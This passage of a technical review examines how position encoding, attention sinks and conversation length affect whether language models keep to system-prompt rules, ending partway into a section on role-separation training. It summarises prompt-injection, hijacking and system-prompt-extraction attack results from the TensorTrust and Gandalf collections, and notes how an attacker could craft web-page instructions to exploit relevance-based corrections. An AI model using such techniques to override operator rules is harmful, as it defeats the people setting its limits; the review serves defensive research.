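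For rotary encoding, the researchers derive a similar trade-off with a much gentler decay, e^(−cx²θ²), where x is the distance in tokens and θ is the rotation speed. At the slowest standard speed and with c = 1, the decay is 1% at 1,000 tokens and 63% at 10,000. The main version of the result considers only the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions. It also assumes that queries and keys are nearly aligned before rotation and that the text is short enough that the pair never turns more than half a circle.

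Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small attention-only networks. Each network received eight labelled items and had to give the label for a final query item. In training, the relevant item was equally likely to be in any position. In testing, they put identical items at two positions, made one of them the correct answer, and then swapped which one was correct. The difference in accuracy measures a preference for position alone. Deeper networks favoured earlier positions more, whatever the encoding. The decay mask and RoPE both reduced this preference, the decay mask considerably more.

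Training data also mattered. In another experiment, where the answer was always in the first or last position during training, two-layer networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned to favour only the first position. With RoPE, they learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle. No other training distribution produced that dip. Chat data might create a similar pattern, since standing rules come first and the newest request comes last, but Wu and colleagues leave open what position preferences natural language contains.

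The mask also gives models information about absolute position, which RoPE scores lack. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) attributes this information to two effects. First, the softmax divides by a sum that has more terms for later tokens, so the same score gives a different weight at position 10 than at position 1,000. Second, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector develops differently from all others and leaves a positional trace in the residual stream.

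### How heads use fast and slow rotations

The assumption that RoPE weakens distant text is disputed. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, showed that the decay depends on queries and keys being aligned to begin with. If they start out misaligned, their score can rise with distance. For any query and any distance, some key's score peaks at exactly that distance. With random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance.

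Barbero and colleagues measured how long the query and key arrows were in each rotating pair of a trained model, Gemma 7B. Length limits how much a pair can add to the score. Most of the length was in the slow pairs. Fast pairs were prominent mainly in the first and last layers, in heads that attend to a fixed relative position. One first-layer head attends to the previous token, apparently through the same one-step offset between query and key that Jonasson found in Phi-1. Barbero and colleagues also proved that a head without positional encoding cannot produce this pattern.

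Slow pairs, which barely react to small shifts, suit matching by content. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested their importance directly. They gave three models questions with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and switched off parts of the query vector in the heads that fetch information from far back. These vectors have 128 dimensions, two to a pair. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

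| Model | Unchanged | Fastest 16 off | Slowest 16 off | Slowest 32 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 55.0 | 27.7 | 15.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.7 | 61.3 | 19.9 | 0.6 |

The fastest dimensions contributed nothing measurable to this task. In Llama, switching off the slowest 16 cut accuracy from 60% to 14% when the answer was in the first document, farthest from the question, but did not lower accuracy when the answer was in the last document. OLMo showed the same pattern more weakly. Qwen lost accuracy at every distance, so its slow dimensions must matter for nearby text too.

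However, even the slow pairs keep turning. At 0.0001 radian per token, two arrows that start aligned point in opposite directions after about 31,400 tokens, and over 128,000 tokens the angle between them goes through two full circles. The score for a perfect match in meaning then depends on where the match is. For a head with a single rotating pair, Barbero and colleagues proved that once a text is long enough, the head can no longer keep nearly all its attention on a chosen token, because some other distance eventually gives an equally high score.

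Llama 3's developers slowed the slowest rotation to about 1/500,000 radian per token, so that pair of dimensions turns only a quarter of a radian over 128,000 tokens. When Barbero and colleagues left the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated in a 2-billion-parameter model, its predictions improved slightly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, where each head learned its own rotation speeds, deeper layers learned slower ones. Heads also needed slower rotations to find a word within a wider range of positions.

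The two kinds of head would make an instruction vulnerable to different changes in position. A change of one or two position IDs could disrupt a head that finds the token next to a role tag, but would hardly affect one that looks up a rule by its meaning. A gap of tens of thousands of tokens could disrupt the second kind, even if the local structure around the rule stays intact.

### Attention sinks

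The most visible preference for early text in trained models is the attention sink. In a typical prompt, Llama 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the marker that begins the sequence, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). A sink can take most of the attention but supply little of the content, because an attention block multiplies each weight by a value vector before passing it on. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, whereas a weight of 0.2 on one of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.4. A sink is therefore not necessarily the collapse that Wu and colleagues predict.

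*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, groups explanations for attention sinks into several families. One starts from the softmax, whose weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant to a head, so the head has to put that weight where it has little effect. A head in Gemma 7B fits this explanation well. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning marker, which has the shortest value vector.

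Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues add a reason why models would need such idle heads. Repeated averaging makes tokens' vectors more and more alike, and sinks slow this down. When the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had also removed the beginning marker. This result supports the claim that sinks reduce mixing between tokens. It is weaker evidence for their claim that sinks are necessary, because removing a marker that was always present in training may disrupt the model in other ways.

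Other explanations concern how a sink forms. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token and the length of that token's vector both jump around layer 2. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that a different normalisation (the step that rescales vectors before each block) can leave sinks in place while suppressing the few very large values in the vector that had looked like their cause. The researchers could also suppress either the large values or the sinks without making the model worse at predicting text, which counts against the idea that sinks are indispensable. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced GPT-2's sink to three interacting components, but models that lack any one of these still form sinks, so different architectures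 evidently form them in different ways.

The mask probably helps determine which token becomes the sink. Wu and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, sinks appeared on the absolute first token under a sliding window and on all the prefix tokens under a prefix mask, which is where their theorems place the convergence. But a sudden jump at one layer and very short value vectors do not look like a gradual build-up of content. The softmax account better explains why heads use a sink at all.

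Researchers also disagree about whether the sink only absorbs surplus attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts that view with another, in which the model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later. This matters for steering by attention, because taking weight from the sink should be harmless if it is empty but might not be if it stores information.

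In either case, a sink on the beginning marker does not directly strengthen the system instruction that follows it. It may even give recent text more influence, since Sun and colleagues found that sinks bias individual heads towards short-range connections.

### What measurements find in trained models

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured position bias in GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They moved a ten-word window along a text so that every word appeared once at every position, and used gradients to estimate how much each position contributed to the predicted next word. The last two positions received about 30 to 40% of the total in early layers, compared with 20% under an even spread, and their share grew with depth until the final token received nearly all of it. The first two positions received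 over 25% in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, but little in Phi-2, and their share declined in later layers. Scrambling the words left the distribution across positions almost unchanged.

This seems to conflict with the theorem, in which the first token gains influence with every layer, partly because the two studies measure different things. Wu and colleagues trace content back to the input token it came from, while Rahimi and colleagues score the position that holds the information at a given layer. A transformer predicts the next word from the last token's final vector, so the second method must give that position all the credit in the last layer, wherever its content came from. In the three-token example, it would give token 3 a final score of 100%, even though 79% of that token's content came from token 1. The method therefore produces some growth in recency by itself.

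The theory's simplifications account for another part, and the most important is probably that it omits the residual stream. With a residual stream, the last token keeps much of its own content. Suppose each layer in the example keeps half of the old vector and takes half from attention. After three layers, the shares of tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. The first token still has the largest share, but the last now has more than the middle one. This is the U-shape often linked to the loss of mid-prompt information in long texts.

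In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derived an exact formula for this kind of uniform attention and compared it with a 24-layer Qwen2 model that had random weights. The influence of the 2,048 input positions closely followed the predicted U-shape, and switching RoPE off made almost no difference. The U-shape can therefore exist before training. The RoPE result applies only to untrained models, because queries and keys favor particular distances only after training.

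In a trained model, the balance between old content and attention differs from layer to layer. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured it and added it to the theory. They write each layer as

R = (1 − λ)I + λA,

where λ is the weight of the attention branch and I leaves every token as it is. The causal mask shifts influence towards early text. A smaller λ shifts it towards recent text, and so does an encoding that favours nearby tokens. Under assumptions much like those of Wu and colleagues, collapse onto the first token happens only if the λ values of all layers add up to infinity. A residual stream alone doesn't prevent it. With λ fixed at one half, the first of the three example tokens reaches 0.90 after ten layers.

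The researchers then compared the predictions with the influence of each input token in ten trained models on three collections of text. They estimated influence from how strongly a small change in the token's vector would alter the probability of the predicted next word. The distance between a predicted and a measured profile is the average proportion of the text's length over which influence would have to move to make them match:

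| Theory | Mean distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| Attention only (Wu and colleagues) | 0.62 |
| Half old content, half attention | 0.60 |
| Measured balance in each layer | 0.09 |

This is a fairer test than the layer-by-layer study because it measures the quantity that the theories describe. It shows that the complete collapse is an artefact of leaving out or misjudging the residual stream, but the pull towards early text is real. The prediction for the models with a decay mask used no information about the content of the texts, whereas the prediction for the RoPE models used average attention patterns from the trained model. Some of the fit for the RoPE models therefore reflects what the model learned rather than its architecture.

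Other simplifications may matter too. The theorem applies to a model with a single attention head and no feed-forward blocks, and it leaves out differences in the length of value vectors. Rahimi and colleagues used very short texts, which leave little room for a distinct beginning. They found a clearer dip in the middle with 50-word windows.

### From influence to obedience

All these results concern how much one token affects another token's vector or the next predicted word, not which instruction the model follows. A rule can strongly influence a reply that breaks it, as when the system message requires English and the model apologises in French for not using it. The gradient measures record the size of an effect but not its direction, so the apology would count as influence from the system message. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open even the simpler question of how influence relates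 to success at finding information in a text.

In the 19-token prompt, with uniform attention and no residual stream, "English" and "French" each supply 0.053 of the last token's content after one layer. After three layers, "English" supplies 0.045 and "French" 0.004. If models followed the instruction that supplied more content, they would follow the system message, but most of the Qwen models that Laddha and colleagues tested usually followed the later message. When both instructions are in one message, without the four tokens between them, the shares after three layers are 0.040 and 0.009. The earlier instruction supplies more content in both cases, so the calculation cannot produce the reversal that Laddha and colleagues found at message boundaries.

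None of the theorems covers instructions, roles or boundaries. The nearest evidence on boundaries comes from Chowdhury, who joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without any separator. The influence profile of a trained Qwen2 model had sharp spikes at the joins, while the untrained model's had none. The model therefore learned to be sensitive to where one text ends and another begins, and role tags may well have a similar effect.

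Herasimchyk and colleagues also shifted influence towards early or late text by rescaling the output of the attention blocks, and their theory predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons across six models. Repeating this with prompts that contain two conflicting instructions would show whether the model switches to the instruction that gains influence.

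## Long prompts and conversations, and methods that correct for position

In deployed applications, tens of thousands of tokens can separate a system prompt from the message the model is answering. Because of that distance, the model might fail to retrieve a rule in the system prompt, or it might retrieve the rule but stop acting on it. In Kariyappa and Suh's test, Gemma still recognised the conflict but didn't act on the rule. Most long-context research tests only retrieval.

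### Finding information in a long prompt

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) named the classic problem of models missing information in the middle of a long prompt. They gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when the document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was tenth. With no documents, it scored 56%.

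Position effects persist in 2026, but they differ greatly between models and tasks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem either at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. The table gives accuracy at the longest setting when the other text consisted of similar problems with worked solutions:

| Developer | Earlier model, end / middle | Newer model, end / middle |
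|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 96% / 8% | 100% / 68% |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 90% / 56% | 96% / 98% |
| DeepSeek | 98% / 98% | 100% / 96% |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 98% / 92% | 94% / 96% |

The newer models lose much less in the middle, but the earlier Xiaomi and Zhipu models were lighter "Flash" versions, so size may explain part of the gain. Each condition had only 50 problems, and in this comparison no drop smaller than 32 points passed the researchers' strict significance test.

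When the surrounding problems had no solutions, the newer models also did worse on problems in the middle, even with 8,000 tokens. They solved 98 to 100% of problems placed at the end, but for problems in the middle the rates were 44% for Xiaomi's model, 64% for Zhipu's, 68% for DeepSeek's and 78% for Moonshot's. Among the earlier models, 76% of wrong answers to a problem in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% for a problem at the end. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought every model to within 4 percentage points of its score for problems at the end.

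The models could still solve the problem, but they often answered the wrong request. This makes the experiment closer to choosing between instructions than to looking up a fact. All the requests had the same rank, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have been more likely to answer the middle one if it had ranked higher.

Plain lookup can be far more robust to position. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no dip in performance in the middle through 97.5% of Claude's context window when a drug, a target and an assay together identified each fact uniquely. *MGAL* (2026) did find the dip on tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models were best at choosing a missing sentence when it belonged in the middle. The paper attributes that peak to shallow cues such as repeated words. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) found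 that models located records more reliably near the end of 80,000-token tool outputs. Moving the answer changed performance by 5% for GPT-4o and by 75% for Mistral-large.

Nobody has yet published the equivalent measurements at a million tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (September 2026) sets out a protocol for testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 at seven lengths from 4,000 to a million tokens. The protocol would measure the attention sink and the "recency gap", which is recall of facts from the last quarter of the text minus recall from the first. The results so far come from four networks of about a million parameters each, trained on sequences of 96 tokens and tested on sequences of at most 768.

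In the standard network, the recency gap was −11 points at 96 tokens and +15 at 768, which suggests that its preference shifted from early to late text beyond the training length. But the gap at 96 tokens had a standard deviation of 16.5 points across training runs, and recall was only 26 to 35%, when guessing among the values in the text would score 25%. The researchers conclude that sinks and position bias vary independently, but these networks are weak evidence for that. A cleaner result came from training the network to predict only the final answer. The sink shrank from 32% to 5% of attention and recall stayed the same, so removing a sink does not necessarily improve retrieval.

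### Length or competing text

A longer prompt usually contains more material that resembles what the model needs to retrieve. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) separated the effect of length from the effect of similar material in five models of up to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained one sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. The surrounding text was either neutral or made of sentences in the same format, and the total length was the same in both cases.

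Because attention uses a softmax, the type of text could matter more than its amount. Suppose the right sentence has an attention score of 12 and every filler token scores 0. Even with 32,000 filler tokens, the sentence gets 84% of the attention, because its weight is e¹², or about 163,000, and each filler token's weight is 1. If one competing sentence also scores 12, the right sentence gets at most half.

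The results fit this account. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96 to 99% of the time with 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but 11 to 21% of the time with competing sentences at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave the same river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97 to 100% without such a sentence and 25 to 52% with at least one.

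Those prompts don't specify which code for the river is correct, so a model that gives the rival's code has not obviously failed at retrieval. This part of the experiment measures how a model's answers split between two contradictory sources of equal standing. It shows that contradictory text can greatly affect the answers at lengths where neutral text has almost no effect.

Liu also recorded the attention from eight selected heads to the original sentence. This attention explained 35 to 58% of the variation in loss (the fall in the log probability of the correct code), while the logarithm of prompt length explained 2 to 8%. Among prompts without a rival, attention explained 2 to 10%. The experiment did not change the attention, so the link is only predictive.

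Another condition isolated the effect of position IDs by hiding the neutral text from attention but still counting its tokens, so the sentence stayed just as far from the question. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell to about 50%, far below the score with the same text visible. Liu attributes this to long gaps in the numbering, which never occur in training. A large jump in position IDs can therefore lower accuracy by itself, but the size of that drop is a poor measure of the effect of ordinary distance.

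*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) provides evidence from more natural material that competition plays a role. Models recovered answers more often when less similar passages replaced the closest competitors and the context length stayed nearly the same.

Neutral text can still do harm, however. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) told models something false, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for the capital. Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated prose before the question raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B. In other model families, it often lowered that share, by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 and 39 in Ministral-3. A system rule that goes against a model's default behavior may resemble these false statements, which conflict with what the model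 learned in training, so extra text with no opposing instruction could still weaken the rule.

### Rules that fade over a conversation

A model has to apply a standing rule in every reply without being reminded, whereas it only has to look up a fact when someone asks for it. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models keep following such rules by having two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To test a given round, they replaced the partner's message with a fixed question and scored the reply with a program.

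Across 200 conversations, the model followed its own prompt less and less. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could infer only from the partner's messages. The model drifted from its own prompt even when the partner had no special instruction.

Li and colleagues measured attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, and show results for a single head over 12 conversations. The head's share of attention on the system prompt dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost flat within a reply. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the share would have shrunk with every new token, so token count alone does not explain the pattern. They acknowledge that the drop in attention is only correlated with the drift. Boosting attention to the system prompt reduced drift in the larger model, but this does not prove that the natural drop caused the drift. Every round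 also added both distance and new conversation, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on 500 system messages, each followed by five user turns. A conversation passes its stability measure at turn 5 only if the model met every relevant rule in all five turns, so the score can only fall as the conversation continues. When the requests were unrelated, GPT-4o fell from 77.8% at turn 1 to 26.4% at turn 5. A model that succeeded on each turn independently 77.8% of the time would end at 28.5%, so almost the whole decline could occur without any weakening of the system message's influence. When later requests depended on earlier ones, GPT-4o fell from 84.8% to 33.7%. The same calculation gives 43.9%, so more of this decline could reflect a real weakening.

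*SysBench* also measured attention, averaged over all heads and layers of three open models. The share going to the system message fell as conversations went on, and faster in the dependent conversations. The share was nearly the same when the researchers sent the same text as a user message, so the role tag evidently drew little extra attention. The tag could still affect how the model uses the text, but this comparison did not measure obedience.

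Another test replaced the model's earlier replies with correct ones. This improved later replies in conversations where turns depended on earlier ones, but when the turns were unrelated, the change was about the size of random variation. A model's own mistakes can therefore contribute to what looks like the system prompt losing influence.

Newer tests use longer conversations. In *SEQUOR* (2026), models must follow constraints taken from real conversations over 50 turns. Accuracy declined even when the only constraint came from the first turn. When constraints were added or replaced at random points, accuracy fell by 27% on average between the first and last turns. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of such tests, replacing a constraint mid-conversation restored accuracy to its initial level, but accuracy then declined faster than before. The recovery could be explained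 by the new constraint being close to the reply. The faster decline suggests that distance is not the only factor, since the new constraint starts as close to its first reply as the old one did. These tests measure only behaviour, and distance and the amount of other text both grow with every turn, so their effects are hard to separate.

Models can also break rules early in a conversation. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found violations within six turns, in conversations that filled at most 6.3% of the context window. It argues that forgetting cannot be the cause and that models may partly be adapting to the latest message. The conversations were too short to run out of room, but the rules could still have lost attention to competing text, which caused harm within 2,048 tokens in Liu's experiment.

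Not every study finds steady decay. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared each model's word probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for keeping to the goal. The divergence fluctuated around a stable level, and reminders at turns 4 and 7 usually lowered it. To estimate the level, the researchers fitted

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence,

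which gives a stable point at −a/b when b is negative. For Llama-3.1-8B, this point was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. But random measurement error also makes b negative, because an unusually high reading tends to precede a lower one, so the fit is weak evidence of a force that pulls the model back. The study measured no attention, and difference from GPT-4.1 is not the same as disobedience. A reminder is also both recent and repeated, so its success does not show which of these helped.

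Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, came closest to isolating the effect of later text. The experiment gave a model two different prompts followed by exactly the same human-written passage, then compared the residual streams along that passage. Any difference had to come from the prompts. It shrank roughly as

difference ∝ t^(−α),

where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. In the deeper layers of trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7. At 0.6, the difference at 1,024 tokens is about a twelfth of what it was at 16. Two unrelated prompts converged at the same rate as two that differed in one word.

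The prompts in this measurement were ordinary sentences, not rules, and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Still, the result shows that a prompt's trace can fade even when nothing in the later text contradicts it. The trace faded somewhat more slowly when the later passage's sentences were in random order, perhaps because coherent text gives the model more relevant recent material. Attention weights alone predicted the fading poorly, partly because attention sinks receive weight without carrying information about the prompt.

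In another test, Xiang let the models write freely. After 512 tokens, a classifier could no longer recover details of the prompt from the text, but it could still identify the prompt's language in 81 to 84% of cases, probably because each sentence in a language makes the next more likely to be in that language. A rule such as "answer in French" could persist in the same way, through the model's own French replies, and one lapse into English would then make further lapses more likely. This would fit the *SysBench* finding on corrected replies. It also means that good compliance late in a conversation does not show that the model still draws on the system message.

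### Correcting for position without moving the text

Developers often cannot reorder a prompt, and retraining is expensive. Three methods from 2024 instead change the computation while the model runs.

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, treat the attention that a document receives as a sum:

measured attention = relevance + effect of position.

The method estimates the second term by placing an uninformative dummy document at each position and recording the attention it gets. Suppose the first document in a prompt receives 0.10 and a middle one 0.06, while the dummy receives 0.08 in the first position and 0.02 in the middle one. Subtracting the dummy's attention leaves 0.02 for the first document and 0.04 for the middle one, so the middle one ranks higher. The method then rescales the attention weights so that each document's total reflects its corrected relevance.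 On question answering with retrieved documents, it beat earlier methods by up to 15 percentage points.

The sum is a simplification, because a relevant document might gain more from a good position than a dummy document does. If so, subtracting the same amount from both cannot correct both. Changing attention weights also does not remove any positional information already in the documents' vectors.

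In *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) target the trace of absolute position that the causal mask leaves in the residual stream. This trace makes some of the stream's dimensions rise or fall steadily from the start of a text to its end. They search for such dimensions, then use a small set of examples to choose the one whose adjustment helps most. When computing attention for the last token, they multiply that dimension by a fixed factor, which weakens the positional signal in the queries and keys. They compute attention for the other tokens as before, which limits side effects. Changing this one dimension improved results by up to 15.2% on tasks such as multi-document question answering. If the dimension also carries other information, the scaling will distort that too.

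Both methods reduce position bias without guaranteeing that it disappears. Ziqi Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, designed a procedure called PINE whose output does not depend on the order of the documents at all. It works in three steps:

1. It lifts the causal mask between documents, so that each can attend to all the others. No document gains an advantage by coming first.
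2. For each token, it calculates how strongly that token would attend to every document if there were no rotary encoding, and ranks the documents by the result.
3. It assigns new position IDs according to this ranking, with the most important document nearest to the token, and computes attention with them.

If a token in the question ranks document B above A and A above C, the model treats them as if they came in the order C, A, B, whatever their order in the prompt. Different tokens can produce different rankings, so the procedure needs extra computation. When models judged which of two answers to a reasoning problem was better, PINE raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. PINE suits this task because the order of the two answers should not matter.

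Later work questions how much a simple correction can achieve. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, estimated the position effect from the prompt itself, on the assumption that most of its documents are irrelevant, and then subtracted it or divided by it. They used the corrected scores to sort the documents, so their method does change the order. The table gives accuracy on questions with about 28,000 tokens of documents:

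| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort, raw attention | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort, corrected attention | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts, raw attention | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The correction helped only the model with a strong preference for recent text, where it closed just 37% of the gap between sorting once and sorting five times. That figure may be too high, because the researchers chose the settings on the same questions they used for the final scores. Both models are old, but the experiment shows that an estimated position curve can leave out much of what limits a model.

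A 2025 successor keeps the order fixed. According to Tang and colleagues, Qiang and colleagues argue that the prominence of the first token contributes to the U-shape, so they rescale the attention it receives. In the small networks of the September 2026 study, however, a change in the size of a sink did not reliably change position bias, which gives some reason for caution.

The three 2024 methods and Tang and colleagues' sorting were tested on tasks such as finding answers or comparing candidates, none of which involved a conflict between a system rule and a user's request. Among the interventions described so far, only the attention boosts by Li and colleagues and by Xiang were tested on whether a model keeps to a system rule, and those work by favouring a chosen part of the prompt.

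### Why removing order does not establish rank

Laddha and colleagues found that the preference for early or late text often reverses at a message boundary, so these corrections would not transfer easily from documents to instructions. A position curve estimated with dummy documents in a single message could have the wrong sign when instructions in different messages conflict. Researchers would have to place the dummy in every role and on both sides of each message boundary, and the result might still depend on the tools and the task.

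Even a perfect correction would only stop the model from choosing an instruction by its position. The model would still need a good basis for choosing, such as the role tag. Suppose it gives the same reply regardless of the order in which it receives the system's "Answer in English" and the user's "Answer in French". It could do that by always obeying the system, always obeying the user or always answering in English.

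Laddha and colleagues' results suggest that correcting for position would still leave work to do. If removing the effect of order put compliance halfway between its levels with the system message first and last, Qwen3-14B with thinking on would follow the operator's policy in 43% of conflicts, and gpt-oss-120b in 81%. The difference between the two models would come from how they treat roles, labels and content, which a position correction does not change.

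Relevance is also a doubtful substitute for rank. Hsieh and colleagues' method shifts attention to the text that seems most relevant, and PINE moves such text closer. Both are meant to do this for documents, but an attacker can write an instruction in a web page so that it closely matches the user's task, and either method might then increase its influence. A general rule such as "never share project details" may seem less relevant to the request even though it should take precedence.

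Complete order-independence would also prevent a model from favoring the later of two conflicting requests from the same user, which is a legitimate use of order. A correction suited to the instruction hierarchy would have to ignore order between sources of different rank but respect it between messages of the same rank, so it would require the rank of each message as an input.

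## Training with position gaps or source markers on every token

A developer can mark the source of each token for a model through the token's position ID or its vector. Both approaches keep the prompt's order but require training, because an ordinary model hasn't learned what the extra signal means. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses position IDs because fine-tuned models were found to rely on unreliable cues to separate system text from user text.

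### Learning roles or recognising attacks

A model trained on attacks in user messages may resist new attacks because it has learned to treat user text differently from system text, or merely because it recognises text that looks like an attack. A test that always puts the attack in the user message can't distinguish between these explanations.

Wang and colleagues checked this on a GPT-3.5 model that they had fine-tuned on conflicts modelled on Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and the user then made one. The researchers added a sentence that cancelled the restriction, either to the user's message or to the system message, and counted refusals:

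| Model | Cancelled by the user | Cancelled in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| After fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

After training, the model refused about as often no matter who cancelled the restriction. The test had only 50 prompts, and a system message that cancels its own rule is an unusual case. Still, a model that respected roles should have refused less often when the system message lifted the rule, but training made this model refuse more often.

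For the main experiments, the researchers therefore trained only on harmless examples and tested only on attacks. The training set had about 2,300 examples built on 50 system instructions, such as summarising or translating a text. GPT-4 wrote user messages that could be read either as material to work on or as requests. For instance, the system instruction is to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply is "Hypothetical", rather than an answer to the user's question.

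User text is always data in this setting, so a model that follows instructions in it has made a mistake. This makes failures easy to interpret, but it leaves out ordinary chats, where users give instructions the model should follow.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. Gemma's chat format had no system role, so they added one. They trained only the query and key matrices, so training could change where tokens attend but not directly change how a token's vector becomes the value it passes on.

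In the tests, the system message tells the model to check a password, and the user's message tries to get around that. Three of the four attack collections try to extract the system prompt and the fourth tries to gain access. All come from online games in which players try to trick a model. The table shows how often Llama resisted:

| Training | TensorTrust hijacking | TensorTrust extraction | Gandalf Ignore | Gandalf Summarization |
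|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 0% | 10% |
| Harmless examples | 33% | 33% | 86% | 90% |
| Swapped examples added | 72% | 96% | 94% | 94% |

### The task-type shortcut

The middle row looks like good progress for a model that had seen no attacks in training, but some of the remaining failures were on easy cases. The model would drop its password check when a user asked for a grammar check, a request similar to the tasks it had learned to carry out for the system.

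Wang and colleagues suspected that the model was recognising instructions by the type of task rather than by their role. To test this, they swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples, so that the original instruction became data and vice versa. The model mostly gave the same answer as before, whereas one that used roles would have changed its answer.

They then added swapped examples with the correct answers to the training set, so that task type no longer predicted role. The last row of the table shows the results. The biggest gain was on TensorTrust extraction, where resistance rose from 33% to 96%.

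### Closeness to the start

All the system messages so far contained only the key instruction. Real system messages often also include general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before or after the key instruction. When the researchers put such sentences before it, the Llama model trained with swapped examples resisted far fewer attacks. Putting the same sentences after it reduced the model's resistance much less.

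Extra sentences add meaning as well as distance, so the researchers built a simpler test to separate the two. The correct reply is "Yes" or "No", depending on whether the user's text contains a password, while the user's text tries to make the reply begin with a different word. The researchers could then read the result from the model's scores for these three words as the first token of the reply. They moved the key instruction away from the opening tokens in three ways:

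- They inserted neutral sentences. The first few cut accuracy from 100% to below 50%, and more sentences lowered it gradually.
- They inserted "empty" tokens, such as line breaks, which add length but almost no meaning.
- They shifted the position IDs of the key instruction and inserted nothing.

Each change weakened the key instruction's hold, and the effect grew with distance. The third is the cleanest evidence, because the text stayed exactly the same. The sudden drop after the first neutral sentences suggests that their meaning also mattered. Wang and colleagues think the model took the text nearest the start as its instruction and gave everything after it, including the real task and the user's text, equal standing. (Probes of other models also suggest that early text resembles system text internally.)

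With rotary encoding, shifting the position IDs of all the text from the key instruction onwards by the same amount changes only that text's distance from the opening tokens. The effect therefore has to come from attention to those tokens.

The opening tokens include the start marker, which is usually an attention sink, and the system role tag. Wang and colleagues suspect that models mark early tokens through something like the sink, but their result would look the same if the model identified system text by its closeness to the system tag. Laddha and colleagues found that the first line in a message has an advantage, which leaves a similar question open. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting the gap between the start marker and the system tag while keeping the tag next to the key instruction.

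The model may have learned the shortcut of favouring the start from its training examples, in which the key instruction always opened the system message. The experiment therefore doesn't show that chat models in general favour the start. Most of the Qwen models that Laddha and colleagues tested favoured the later of two messages.

### A gap between system and user text

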